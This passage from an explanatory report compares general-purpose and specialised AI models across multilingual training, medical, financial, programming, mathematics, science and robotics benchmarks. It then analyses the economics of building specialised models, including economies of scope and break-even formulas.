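The theorem also does not support the argument from finite resources, because it compares algorithms by the number of options they try and ignores computing time. It rules out a system that beats all others on every conceivable problem, but leaves open whether a single model could be the best at translation, programming and tax advice.

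### How tasks compete inside a network

The argument that tasks compete is based on how networks learn. A gradient measures how much an error would change if a parameter increased slightly, and training moves the parameter in the direction that reduces the error. When two tasks share a parameter, their gradients can point in opposite directions.

Suppose that a tiny network rates words as pleasant (+1) or unpleasant (−1), and stores one number, w, for the word "gift". In English a gift is pleasant, but in German "Gift" means poison. With squared errors, the two tasks give:

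English error = (w − 1)², with gradient 2(w − 1)

German error = (w + 1)², with gradient 2(w + 1)

At w = 0, the English gradient is −2 and the German gradient is +2. If both languages count equally, the gradients cancel out, and training stops with an error of 1 in each language. Two separate networks would each reach an error of zero. Researchers call the extra error from sharing one network negative transfer, or interference.

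A slightly larger network can avoid the conflict. If it has a second number, v, that it adds only when the text is German, then w = 1 and v = −2 give the right rating in both languages. Extra parameters help here because the network can detect the language of the text.

The same sharing can also help. "Hotel" means the same in English and German, so the gradients from both languages push its rating in the same direction, and German examples improve the English rating. This effect, called positive transfer, matters most when one task has little data of its own.

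### Transfer in larger models

Experiments with language and speech models suggest that interference often shrinks as models grow. *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (2020) found interference even in languages with little training data, and more of it between distant languages. Adding similar languages did not remove it. *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (2022) reported that, for translation into English, interference appeared only in the smallest model, when it had far more training data than it could absorb. Larger models gained substantially from learning several languages together.

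*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which describes OpenAI's speech model Whisper, compared models trained only to transcribe English with models that also learned other languages and tasks. Among small models with the same training compute, the English-only ones were better at transcribing English, but among the largest models, the jointly trained ones were better.

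Longpre and colleagues give a more cautious picture from 774 training runs, with models of up to eight billion parameters. They express the average loss (the prediction penalty) for a language as:

L = L∞ + A × K⁰·¹¹ / Nᵅ + B × K⁻⁰·⁰⁴ / Dᵝ

K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The exponent 0.11 means that each extra language takes up some of the model's capacity. The exponent −0.04 means that each language needs slightly less data of its own, because the model also learns from data in the other languages.

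According to the formula, covering four times as many languages without making the model worse at any of them requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much data in total, or 32% less data per language. Training compute rises by a factor of about 3.8 (1.4 × 2.74). Training four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages, would take four times the original compute. One large model therefore saves only about 4% of the compute, because the extra capacity it needs offsets most of the saving from sharing data across languages.

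That average hides large differences between pairs of languages. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, while Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language in the comparison. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another had almost no correlation (−0.11) with how much the second helped the first. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but it lost the most efficiency from multilingual training. In the Whisper experiments, by contrast, English transcription eventually gained from the other languages and tasks, so a larger model does not guarantee positive transfer.

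All these experiments mixed related tasks. Whisper's training covered different languages and tasks, but all involved speech, so even its "generalist" version was a purpose-built speech model. The results support broad training within a domain, but they do not show that learning to fold laundry would help a model with proteins, or that a large enough model could learn both without getting worse at either.

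### Learning from a few examples

Broad training also often lets a model learn a new task from a few examples, without any change to its parameters. GPT-3 made this ability widely known in 2020. A hotel that wants to sort complaints into five categories of its own can put two or three examples of each into a language model's instructions, and the model will usually sort new complaints the same way. A purpose-built classifier might need thousands of labelled complaints, because it would have to learn the language as well as the categories.

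By the standard of SAI, which rewards fast learning, this counts in favour of general-purpose models. The advantage is greatest when data is scarce and the new task resembles something in pretraining. It is smaller when an organisation has millions of labelled examples, enough to train a specialist, or when the data is of a kind that may be absent from a language model's training, such as readings from an unusual sensor.

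### The bitter lesson

Supporters of general-purpose models also draw on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. He argued that methods which improve with more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a domain. In his account, researchers repeatedly build their own expertise into systems, and simpler methods overtake these systems as computing becomes cheaper.

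The history of machine learning largely fits this. Goldblum and colleagues describe how researchers once designed separate methods by hand for finding topics in documents and shapes in pictures. Neural networks replaced these methods, at first with different designs for different kinds of data. One design, the transformer, can now do all these jobs.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson but deny that it counts against specialisation. They argue that developers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a good protein model, but that the model will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. AlphaZero, for example, used a general method to learn three board games without studying any human games. But its developers trained a separate network for each game, so every resulting player was a specialist.

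The distinction is sound, and it removes a common argument for general-purpose models. But it doesn't establish that concentrating on one domain always helps. The English-only speech models performed worse than larger models with broader training. Whether focus helps depends on what the other tasks contribute, which the bitter lesson doesn't cover.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

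The dispute became public in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He said that people only seem general to themselves, and that they are bad at chess because they lack the memory to explore enough possible moves.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting well in every computable environment. Hassabis called an architecture general if it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compared brains and AI foundation models to Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation. He also thought it remarkable that people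 invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, they say, limits on time, memory and attention confine it to a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides can be right, because a person may be able to do a computation in principle but not in practice. With enough paper, for example, a person could carry out every step of a chess program by hand. But if the program examines ten million positions in a second, someone who checked one position a minute without sleeping would need 19 years to match that second.

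Much of this disagreement is verbal. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can learn an impressive range of skills. They differ over whether to call that combination "general", which no experiment could settle. The two sides also largely agree about the language models of early 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and LeCun also denied that large language models were a path to human-level intelligence.

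Their forecasts differ more. LeCun called predictions of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional", while DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg said that a minimal form of it could arrive as early as 2028. Testing these forecasts over time will require agreeing beforehand on what a minimal form would have to do.

The claim about proteins and laundry is the easiest to test by experiment. Researchers could train one model on proteins, one on robot movements and one on both, and compare them at several sizes. To test fairly whether finite resources favour specialists, the joint model should get no more compute than the two specialists combined. If it performed worse than the specialists at every size, Goldfeder and colleagues' argument would be much stronger. If it caught up as the models grew, as Whisper did in English, the argument would apply mainly to small models. The researchers would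 also have to decide in advance whether a joint model with separate internal parts counts as one generalist or two specialists, because otherwise both sides could claim that the result supported them.

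## How specialised and general-purpose systems compare on the same tasks

Most comparisons between specialised and general-purpose AI use finished products, which differ in many ways. In a fair comparison, both systems take the same test, use models from about the same date, and have similar amounts of computation for training and answering. A fair comparison also specifies whether the specialised system is purpose-built, adapted or configured.

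Measuring what medical training adds to a model requires testing the base model too. If a medical model scores 70% and a newer general-purpose model scores 80%, the medical training may have been useless, or it may have added 15 points to a base model that scored only 55%. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did no better than several general-purpose ones. But the models also differed in architecture, scale and overall capability, so the result does not show that medical fine-tuning is ineffective.

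### Medical exam questions in 2023

Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general language model fine-tuned on medical questions, led several medical benchmarks in 2023. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could beat Med-PaLM 2 without medical fine-tuning. Nearly all of the researchers worked at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

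The main test was MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Med-PaLM 2 had scored 86.5%. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with a simple prompt containing five worked examples. It scored 90.2% with a more elaborate method called Medprompt, making 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2.

Medprompt first has GPT-4 write out its reasoning for a large set of practice questions, and discards any reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. For each exam question, it finds the five most similar practice questions and adds them to the prompt with their stored reasoning. GPT-4 then answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and Medprompt selects the most common answer. Med-PaLM 2 used up to 44 model calls per question, so Medprompt's success did not come from more attempts.

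Nori and colleagues also set aside a fifth of the questions in each benchmark until the end. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on these and 90.6% on the rest, which suggests that they had not simply tuned the method to the test. They could not rule out that some questions were in GPT-4's pretraining data.

GPT-4 with Medprompt beat Med-PaLM 2, a model adapted to medicine, but it was also configured for the task, because Medprompt took its examples from medical practice questions. The result is therefore not a simple win for general-purpose AI. The same method improved GPT-4's results about as much in subjects such as law and accounting, so a developer could build similar systems for other exams without retraining the model. The comparison is less useful for judging the value of medical training, because Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4 had different base models.

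### What medical fine-tuning adds

MedGemma is a cleaner test because Google released both the adapted model and its base, Gemma 3. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares the two with larger general-purpose models. The researchers work at Google, which developed all three models below. Higher scores are better, but only scores in the same row are comparable because the X-ray test uses a different measure from the others.

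| Test | MedGemma 27B (adapted) | Gemma 3 27B (its base) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 86.2 | 74.9 | 93.9 |
| Harder medical questions (MedXpertQA, text only) | 25.7 | 15.7 | 43.1 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 49.9 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| Tissue slides | 71.6 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| Skin conditions | 71.7 | 66.9 | 81.0 |
| Retinal images | 75.3 | 20.3 | 27.7 |

MedGemma scored higher than its base model on every test in the table. It used extra computation while answering the two text tests, which may account for some of the gain. But a smaller version without the extra computation improved by a similar amount on MedQA, from 52.4 to 64.1. Medical training therefore helped, though not enough to match a much larger general-purpose model on text.

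MedGemma also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on three of the four kinds of image. Its largest leads were on retinal images and tissue slides, where Sellergren and colleagues had trained it on other examples from the same collections. They had not trained it on CheXpert, where it led by about 13 points, compared with about 48 on retinal images. Training on examples from the same collections probably explains part of the difference. Google has also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with newer models, which might do better.

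Other researchers have found smaller benefits from medical training. In *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests critical reading of biomedical articles, MedGemma and Gemma 3 had similar scores, and some general-purpose models beat the medical models derived from them. *PsychiatryBench* reports an average of 78.5% for MedGemma and 80.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. MedGemma was especially good at assigning specific diagnoses but scored 81.7% on management plans, where the best general-purpose models scored about 96%.

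Adapted models fall behind partly because the base models they are built on soon become outdated. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical text, found that most medical models did worse than general-purpose ones and attributed this partly to outdated base models. It also noted that the medical models were trained mainly on published research, while the benchmark used text from clinical practice.

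Training on data from the workplace can matter more than a model's size. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with only 0.1 billion parameters that sorted patients' online requests better than a medical language model and a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters. Only the small model had trained on the hospital's own requests and learned its administrative categories. The comparison is therefore unequal, but a hospital with thousands of labelled requests does face a choice between training a small model and using a larger one as it is. It could also fine-tune the larger models, which might remove the small model's lead.

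### The dispute over OpenEvidence

The most contested comparison concerns OpenEvidence, a service that answers doctors' questions and cites medical literature. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports the company's estimate that 40% of physicians use it. In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published a study in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed OpenEvidence and a rival medical product, UpToDate Expert AI.

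Oermann and colleagues first used 500 questions from two public benchmarks and had three AI models judge the answers. Peer reviewers objected that general-purpose models might have been trained on the benchmark answers. The researchers then added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians, and three physicians from a panel of 12 rated each answer without knowing which system had produced it. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest because the researchers had earlier asked for access to its system for an in-house medical AI. Oermann stands by the study and says the researchers disclosed their relevant interests.

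Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They used 620 questions that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, and 149 practising physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialties without knowing which system had written each one. The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost.

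| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

Answer length may explain some of GPT-5.5's poor result. Its answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was longer. OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, so length does not explain its lead over them.

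The source of the questions is a more serious problem. Feng and colleagues note that the NYU questions came from a hospital version of ChatGPT, whereas theirs came from OpenEvidence. In both studies, the side whose users had supplied the questions won. Doctors may well take different questions to different tools, so each result could be right for the users who supplied its questions. On 187 questions from OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark, OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, but its win difference fell to 14.1 points.

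OpenEvidence also ran the survey. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. Feng and colleagues gave the general-purpose models web search but little other help, so they compared a finished medical product with models not configured for medicine. A developer could narrow the gap by building a comparable system around a general-purpose model, as Medprompt did for exams.

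*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on 1,536 Chinese-language items. Physicians broke each ideal response into separate points, and any safety-critical error reduced the item's score to zero. All ten systems scored at least 0.975 out of 1 on simple questions about guidelines, so those questions could not distinguish between them. The harder items covered written cases and real laboratory reports.

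Two medical systems, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence, had the highest overall scores, at 0.563 and 0.449. Kimi-K3, a general-purpose model, scored almost the same as OpenEvidence, at 0.446. On laboratory reports, OpenEvidence scored highest at 0.447, while Kimi-K3 scored 0.345. But Baichuan-M4 scored lowest on recommending what to do about those reports (0.082), and the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest (0.246).

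The scoring rewards systems that name a source for the medical rule they apply, which suits a product designed to cite literature. Zhao and colleagues warn against generalising to all medical systems, because they tested only two and accessed OpenEvidence through its website, so its test conditions differed from those of the other systems. Their results do show that a medical system can still outperform newer general-purpose models on some text tasks.

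### Financial text

BloombergGPT is a well-known model built for finance. According to *BloombergGPT* (2023), it has 50.6 billion parameters and was trained on 569 billion tokens of financial and general text. Its training compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, was about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, just over half that of GPT-3.

*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares BloombergGPT's published results with those of GPT-4 and of small models trained for single tasks. The table shows scores out of 100.

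| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether news and posts are favourable (FiQA) | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Answering linked questions about financial reports | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on every task except finding names. But BloombergGPT had beaten general-purpose models of roughly its own generation on most of these tasks. On linked questions, for example, the best of three such models scored 36.3, less than BloombergGPT, despite having 176 billion parameters. Financial training therefore seems to have helped when the models were closer in scale. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 won because it was larger. If so, the comparison mainly shows how quickly a larger general-purpose model can overtake a specialist.

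The small models won easily at headlines and names, where the task is to assign fixed labels, but lost to GPT-4 at linked questions, which require calculation and reasoning. Their performance also depended heavily on their training data. A model trained on similar financial documents scored 82.7 for finding names, but the same kind of model scored only 17.2 after training on general text.

Newer tests suggest that a finance-specific language model would have little room to improve on exam questions. On *JFinBench* (2026), which uses the 2026 editions of six Japanese financial certification exams, the leading proprietary models scored near the maximum on all but tax practice. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download, scored 12 points below the best proprietary one. The gap shrank to about 4 points with tools, since tools such as search or calculators can supply some of what training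 leaves out.

Longer financial tasks leave specialised systems more room to compete. *FinTradeBench* (2026) reports that the general-purpose Gemini 3.8 Flash led Vals Finance Agent v2, a benchmark for financial agents, with a score of only 61.44%. A specialised system could still beat that score by handling documents and calculations better, with or without its own model.

### Competitive programming

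In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared specialised and general methods using its own models. It trained o1, a general reasoning model, then adapted it into o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It later trained o3 with more reinforcement learning but gave it no human-designed contest strategy.

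On Codeforces, a competitive programming website whose ratings work much like those in chess, the general-purpose model o1 reached 1673. Further training on programming raised its rating to 1807. Adding a simple filter that rejected programs failing the public tests raised it to 2092, and the full contest strategy raised it to 2214. The filter added more than twice as much as the specialised training. The later general-purpose model o3 reached 2724 without the contest strategy. Its gain over o1 was nearly twice the gain from all the specialised work.

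At the olympiad, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. It grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 out of 600. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had often written a good solution but failed to select it for submission.

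OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems. For each problem, o3 wrote about 1,000 programs and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write. It scored 396. While reasoning, it often wrote a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one. It had developed on its own part of the checking that people had designed for o1-ioi.

Both systems took the same test with the same limit of 50 submissions, but o3 was newer and had more training. The experiment shows that additional general training can replace a particular set of hand-designed methods, but not what those methods would have added to o3. Such methods remain useful for weaker models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method of generating, grouping and ranking programs, which brought the open-weight gpt-oss-120b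 to gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad problems.

### Olympiad mathematics

*AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) explains how Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a symbolic engine for geometry. The engine derives everything that follows from the given facts. If that does not prove the result, the language model adds a point to the diagram and the engine tries again. Few human proofs were available in a suitable form, so the developers generated a large set of artificial ones for training.

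AlphaGeometry performed about as well as a silver medallist on geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and AlphaGeometry2 reached gold-medal level. In July 2024, Google DeepMind combined AlphaGeometry2 with AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check them. Together they scored 28 out of 42 on that year's olympiad, one point below the gold-medal threshold. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them.

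A year later, a version of Google's general-purpose Gemini with a reasoning mode called Deep Think scored 35 on the 2025 problems, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental reasoning model. The scores from the two years are not directly comparable because the problems were different. Google had given Gemini extra training on mathematical reasoning and supplied it with a collection of good solutions and advice on approaching olympiad problems. Its entry was therefore a general-purpose model that had been partly adapted and partly configured.

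The specialised approach still has advantages. A computer can check every step of an AlphaProof proof, while people had to grade Gemini's proofs. Ju and Dong say that problem-specific systems usually need much less data and computing, but rarely transfer to other areas without substantial changes. In geometry, HAGeo reached gold-medal level without a neural network, using fixed rules to choose which points to add to a diagram.

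Specialised and general-purpose systems can also be combined. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve repeatedly ask a language model to improve a program, score each new version automatically, and build on the best ones. In some cases, FunSearch found larger "cap sets" (collections of points with no three in a line) than mathematicians had known. The language model is general-purpose, but the search works only on problems for which someone can write a reliable scoring program.

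### The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. On 3 February 2026, a system by the developer Johan Land led with 72.9%. On 12 February, an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%.

Land's system was a harness built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that combined the results of many attempts, so it relied on a general-purpose model rather than being an alternative to one. Its lead lasted nine days, but Land could have replaced GPT-5.2 with a stronger model, and the same harness might then have led again.

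| System | Kind | Score | Approximate cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | General-purpose model with extended reasoning | 84.6% | $14 |
| Land's system | Configured system using GPT-5.2 | 72.9% | $39 |
| NVARC | Small adapted model | 24% | $0.20 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Purpose-built model with 7 million parameters | 6% | $2 |

NVARC won the 2025 ARC Prize contest, which limited entrants' computing power and used a separate set of hidden puzzles, so its score is not strictly comparable with the leaders' scores. It was far cheaper than the leaders but solved far fewer puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model has less than a thousandth of the parameters of a typical small language model. Neither system is accurate enough for uses that require most answers to be right.

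### Proteins, weather and tables

In several sciences, specialised systems compete mainly with older scientific methods and with one another. Chatbots usually produce text, while these fields need outputs such as the positions of thousands of atoms in a protein or the millions of numbers on a grid that make up a weather forecast. A general-purpose model can run a specialised system and explain the result, but the accuracy then comes from the specialised system.

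AlphaFold established its lead in 2020 at CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. AlphaFold 3, which Abramson and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, covers proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules, and it beat narrower tools at predicting how proteins bind to small molecules and to DNA. Breadth therefore helped within molecular biology, as it did within speech for Whisper.

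In weather forecasting, Lam and colleagues (2023) compared Google DeepMind's GraphCast with the leading conventional forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast length. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute, whereas the conventional method simulates the atmosphere on a supercomputer. But GraphCast still depended on conventional models, which had helped to produce the decades of weather records it learned from.

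Tables of numbers and categories, such as hospital records or lists of loans, are a less clear case because a language model can read them as text. The established specialised systems are decision-tree methods that developers train separately on each table. Hollmann and colleagues (2025) instead trained a network, TabPFN, on millions of artificial tables. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it outperformed the established methods in seconds, even when those had been tuned for hours. TabPFN is built specifically for tables but works across different subjects, so a bank and a hospital can use the same model.

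Language models have their greatest advantage on tables with few labelled examples, as they do on other new tasks. They can use the meaning of column headings. For example, a model trained on medical text can link columns for age and smoking to the risk of heart disease. For data that changes over time, *FinTradeBench* includes a combined system in which TimesFM 2.5, a specialist forecasting model, supplies predictions to GPT-5.4-mini, a general-purpose model that reasons about them.

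### Robot manipulation

In robotics, a policy is the network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Researchers have compared single-task policies, which learn one job on one robot, with broader policies, which learn from many jobs and often many robots.

In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment Collaboration pooled data from 22 kinds of robot. In laboratories with little data of their own, a model trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often than their existing methods. Where data was plentiful, the same model did no better than one trained only on the local robot's data, but a much larger model trained on the pool did better. This second result matches the speech experiments, in which broad training helped only once the model was large enough.

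*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) compared a robot policy trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned for new ones with policies trained from scratch on those new tasks. The evaluators did not know which policy was controlling the robot. The fine-tuned policy was generally better, and needed about a third to a fifth as much data to match a single-task policy.

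In *OpenVLA* (2024), Kim and colleagues found that a single-task robot policy trained from scratch matched or beat their broad model on simple tasks such as putting a carrot in a bowl. The broad model did better when the scene contained several objects and the robot had to follow an instruction about one of them. Such broad policies are still more specialised than a chatbot because they only control robots, although some start from a model trained on internet images and text.

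### The conditions that favour each side

| Case | Specialised system | Better result | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams, 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 (adapted) | GPT-4 with Medprompt (configured) | Different base models |
| Medical images, 2025 models | MedGemma (adapted) | MedGemma on three of four types | Partly familiar data |
| Doctors' questions, 2026 | OpenEvidence | Studies disagree | Questions came from one side's users |
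| Financial questions, 2023 | BloombergGPT (purpose-built) | GPT-4 | GPT-4 was probably much larger |
| Financial headlines, 2023 | Small model trained for the task | Small model | Needs labelled examples |
| Programming olympiad | o1-ioi (adapted, with a harness) | o3 | o3 had more training |
| Mathematical olympiad | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 | Gemini Deep Think | Different problems each year |
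| ARC-AGI-2, February 2026 | Land's system (configured) | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Land's system used an older model |
| Protein structure and weather | AlphaFold and GraphCast (purpose-built) | The specialists | Rivals were not language models |
| Robot manipulation, 2025 | Single-task policies | Broad policy, then fine-tuned | Both were limited to robots |

Text data favours general-purpose models but does not guarantee that they beat specialised ones. GPT-4 beat the specialists at answering financial questions but lost to small models at classifying headlines. This is because the questions require reasoning, while headline classification has a few fixed categories and plenty of labelled examples. The same explanation fits the result from the hospital that sorted patients' requests.

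Automatic checking of answers seems to speed up progress for whoever trains on a task, and general-purpose developers seem to benefit most when the task is also written in language or code. Checkable answers are often cited as an advantage for general-purpose models because developers can use them for reinforcement learning. This fits programming and mathematics, but purpose-built models lead in weather forecasting, where predictions can also be checked automatically.

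The best predictor of a specialised system's success is whether it works with a type of data that general-purpose models are rarely trained on. Proteins, weather, X-rays and retinal images all fit this pattern. Skin conditions, the exception among MedGemma's image tests, also support it because they appear in ordinary photographs, which general-purpose models are trained on in large numbers. This advantage is not permanent, because a general-purpose developer could add retinal images to its training data. Whether it would do so depends on how many customers need them.

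Small specialised systems have an advantage when speed or cost is tightly limited and the task is easy enough for them. A classifier with 0.1 billion parameters can sort requests on modest hardware, and NVARC cost about a seventieth as much per puzzle as Gemini 3 Deep Think. But Land's harness, also a specialised system, cost nearly three times as much per puzzle as Deep Think because it called a large general-purpose model many times.

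The age of the models explains several results that these conditions do not. BloombergGPT, o1-ioi and Land's system each outperformed general-purpose models of their own generation, then lost to a later one. Developers have to rebuild such systems on each new generation of models to keep their lead. This is easiest for a configured system, which can change models without retraining, and hardest for a purpose-built language model, whose developer has to pay for pretraining again.

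## The costs of general and specialised models

A general-purpose model is expensive to train, but its developer can spread the expense over many tasks and customers. A specialised model is usually cheaper to build and can be much cheaper to run, but its developer has to recover the cost from fewer requests. The better choice depends on the volume of work and on how long today's prices and performance last.

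### Economies of scope

Economies of scope exist when producing two things together costs less than producing them separately:

C(a, b) < C(a, 0) + C(0, b)

C is the total cost, a and b are the amounts of the two products, and 0 means none of that product. Economies of scale, by contrast, exist when making more of the same product lowers the cost of each unit.

Suppose a translation model costs $6 million to train and a coding model costs $5 million, but one model that does both costs $8 million. Training them jointly saves $3 million because the tasks share some knowledge and the developer collects text and sets up the chips only once. If the tasks interfered with each other so badly that the joint model had to be far larger and cost $12 million, separate models would be cheaper.

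The computing saved by training one model instead of several can be small. By Longpre and colleagues' formula, one model for four times as many languages needs only about 4% less training compute than four separate models. But the formula leaves out the costs of engineers, safety tests and data centres, which developers also share between tasks.

Joint training can also make a model more expensive to run. The joint model is usually larger, and larger models need more computation for each answer unless only part of the network runs. A customer who only wants translation may therefore pay on every request for parameters that help with code. A specialised model costs extra at the start but less per request.

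### The theory of general-purpose technologies

Economists had a theory of such technologies long before chatbots. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, argue that a few key technologies drive whole eras of economic growth. Their examples include the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors. (Economists abbreviate "general-purpose technology" to GPT, which has nothing to do with the names of OpenAI's models.)

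Bresnahan and Trajtenberg identify three features of general-purpose technologies: many industries use them, they have a lot of room for improvement, and they make research more productive in the industries that use them. The third feature creates a feedback loop. When a language model improves, a start-up that uses it to build software for lawyers gets more from each month of work, so more start-ups try to build such software. Their products bring the model's developer more customers, which makes the next improvement more profitable.

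The loop can be slower than it should be, because each side ignores the other's gains. Suppose an improvement would cost a developer $10 million and bring in $8 million of extra sales, while adding $5 million to the profits of firms that build on the model. The improvement is worth $13 million in total, but the developer would lose $2 million, so the developer doesn't make it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that if the two sides deal only through ordinary market transactions, both will innovate "too little, too late". Progress can slow further when each side finds it hard to forecast what the other will develop.

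In this theory, adapted models and configured systems complement general-purpose models, since each makes the other more valuable. Only purpose-built models compete with general-purpose ones. The theory doesn't predict how the developers of general-purpose models will split the profits with the companies that adapt or configure them, though, and a start-up that does this can still lose its business if the next general-purpose model does the same job unaided.

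### When a specialist pays for itself

Suppose a company sends N requests to a general-purpose model at a cost of g each, for a total of g × N. A specialist costs F to build and s per request, for a total of F + s × N. The totals are equal when:

N = F / (g − s)

If a specialised model costs $300,000 to build and $0.001 per request, and a general-purpose model costs $0.010 per request, the specialised model saves $0.009 per request. Those savings cover the cost of building it after about 33 million requests, which takes about 11 months at 100,000 requests a day.

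If the general-purpose price falls to $0.002, each request saves only $0.001 and the company needs 300 million requests to break even, which would take more than eight years at the same rate. This 80% fall in price raises the break-even volume ninefold because the volume depends on the gap between the two costs. If the price falls to $0.001 or less, the company can never recover the specialised model's development cost through savings. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* similarly argues that AI investments in general have such high development costs that a firm struggles to break even without enough use to spread them over.

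The formula applies mainly to adapted and purpose-built models. A configured system costs much less to set up, but each request still costs as much as it would with a general-purpose model, so better answers have to justify the setup cost. Better answers can also justify adapted and purpose-built models. If each answer saves $0.02 of staff time on corrections, the saving per request in the first example rises to $0.029 and the break-even volume falls to about 10 million. If the specialised model makes more mistakes, the cost of correcting them could cancel the saving.

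A newer general-purpose model may also overtake the specialist before the company has recovered its costs. If accuracy is so important that the company must switch immediately, the savings stop that day. With a lead of L months, the company needs at least this many requests a month:

v = F / (L × (g − s))

At the original prices, a two-year lead requires about 1.4 million requests a month, a one-year lead 2.8 million and a six-month lead 5.6 million.

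General-purpose models change quickly. GPT-6 Astra was on sale in early October 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that by 17 November a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was one of the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index. But a new leader on a general index may be no better at sorting insurance claims. A company has to estimate the lead by running tests on its own work, and it can keep a specialised model that is no longer the best if it is still cheaper and good enough.

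### Price per token

Developers usually charge by the token, and the price of a given level of performance has fallen fast. Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that could reach a fixed score on each of six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and in December 2024 Microsoft's small Phi 4 model beat its score at $0.12 per million. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and score level. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would continue.

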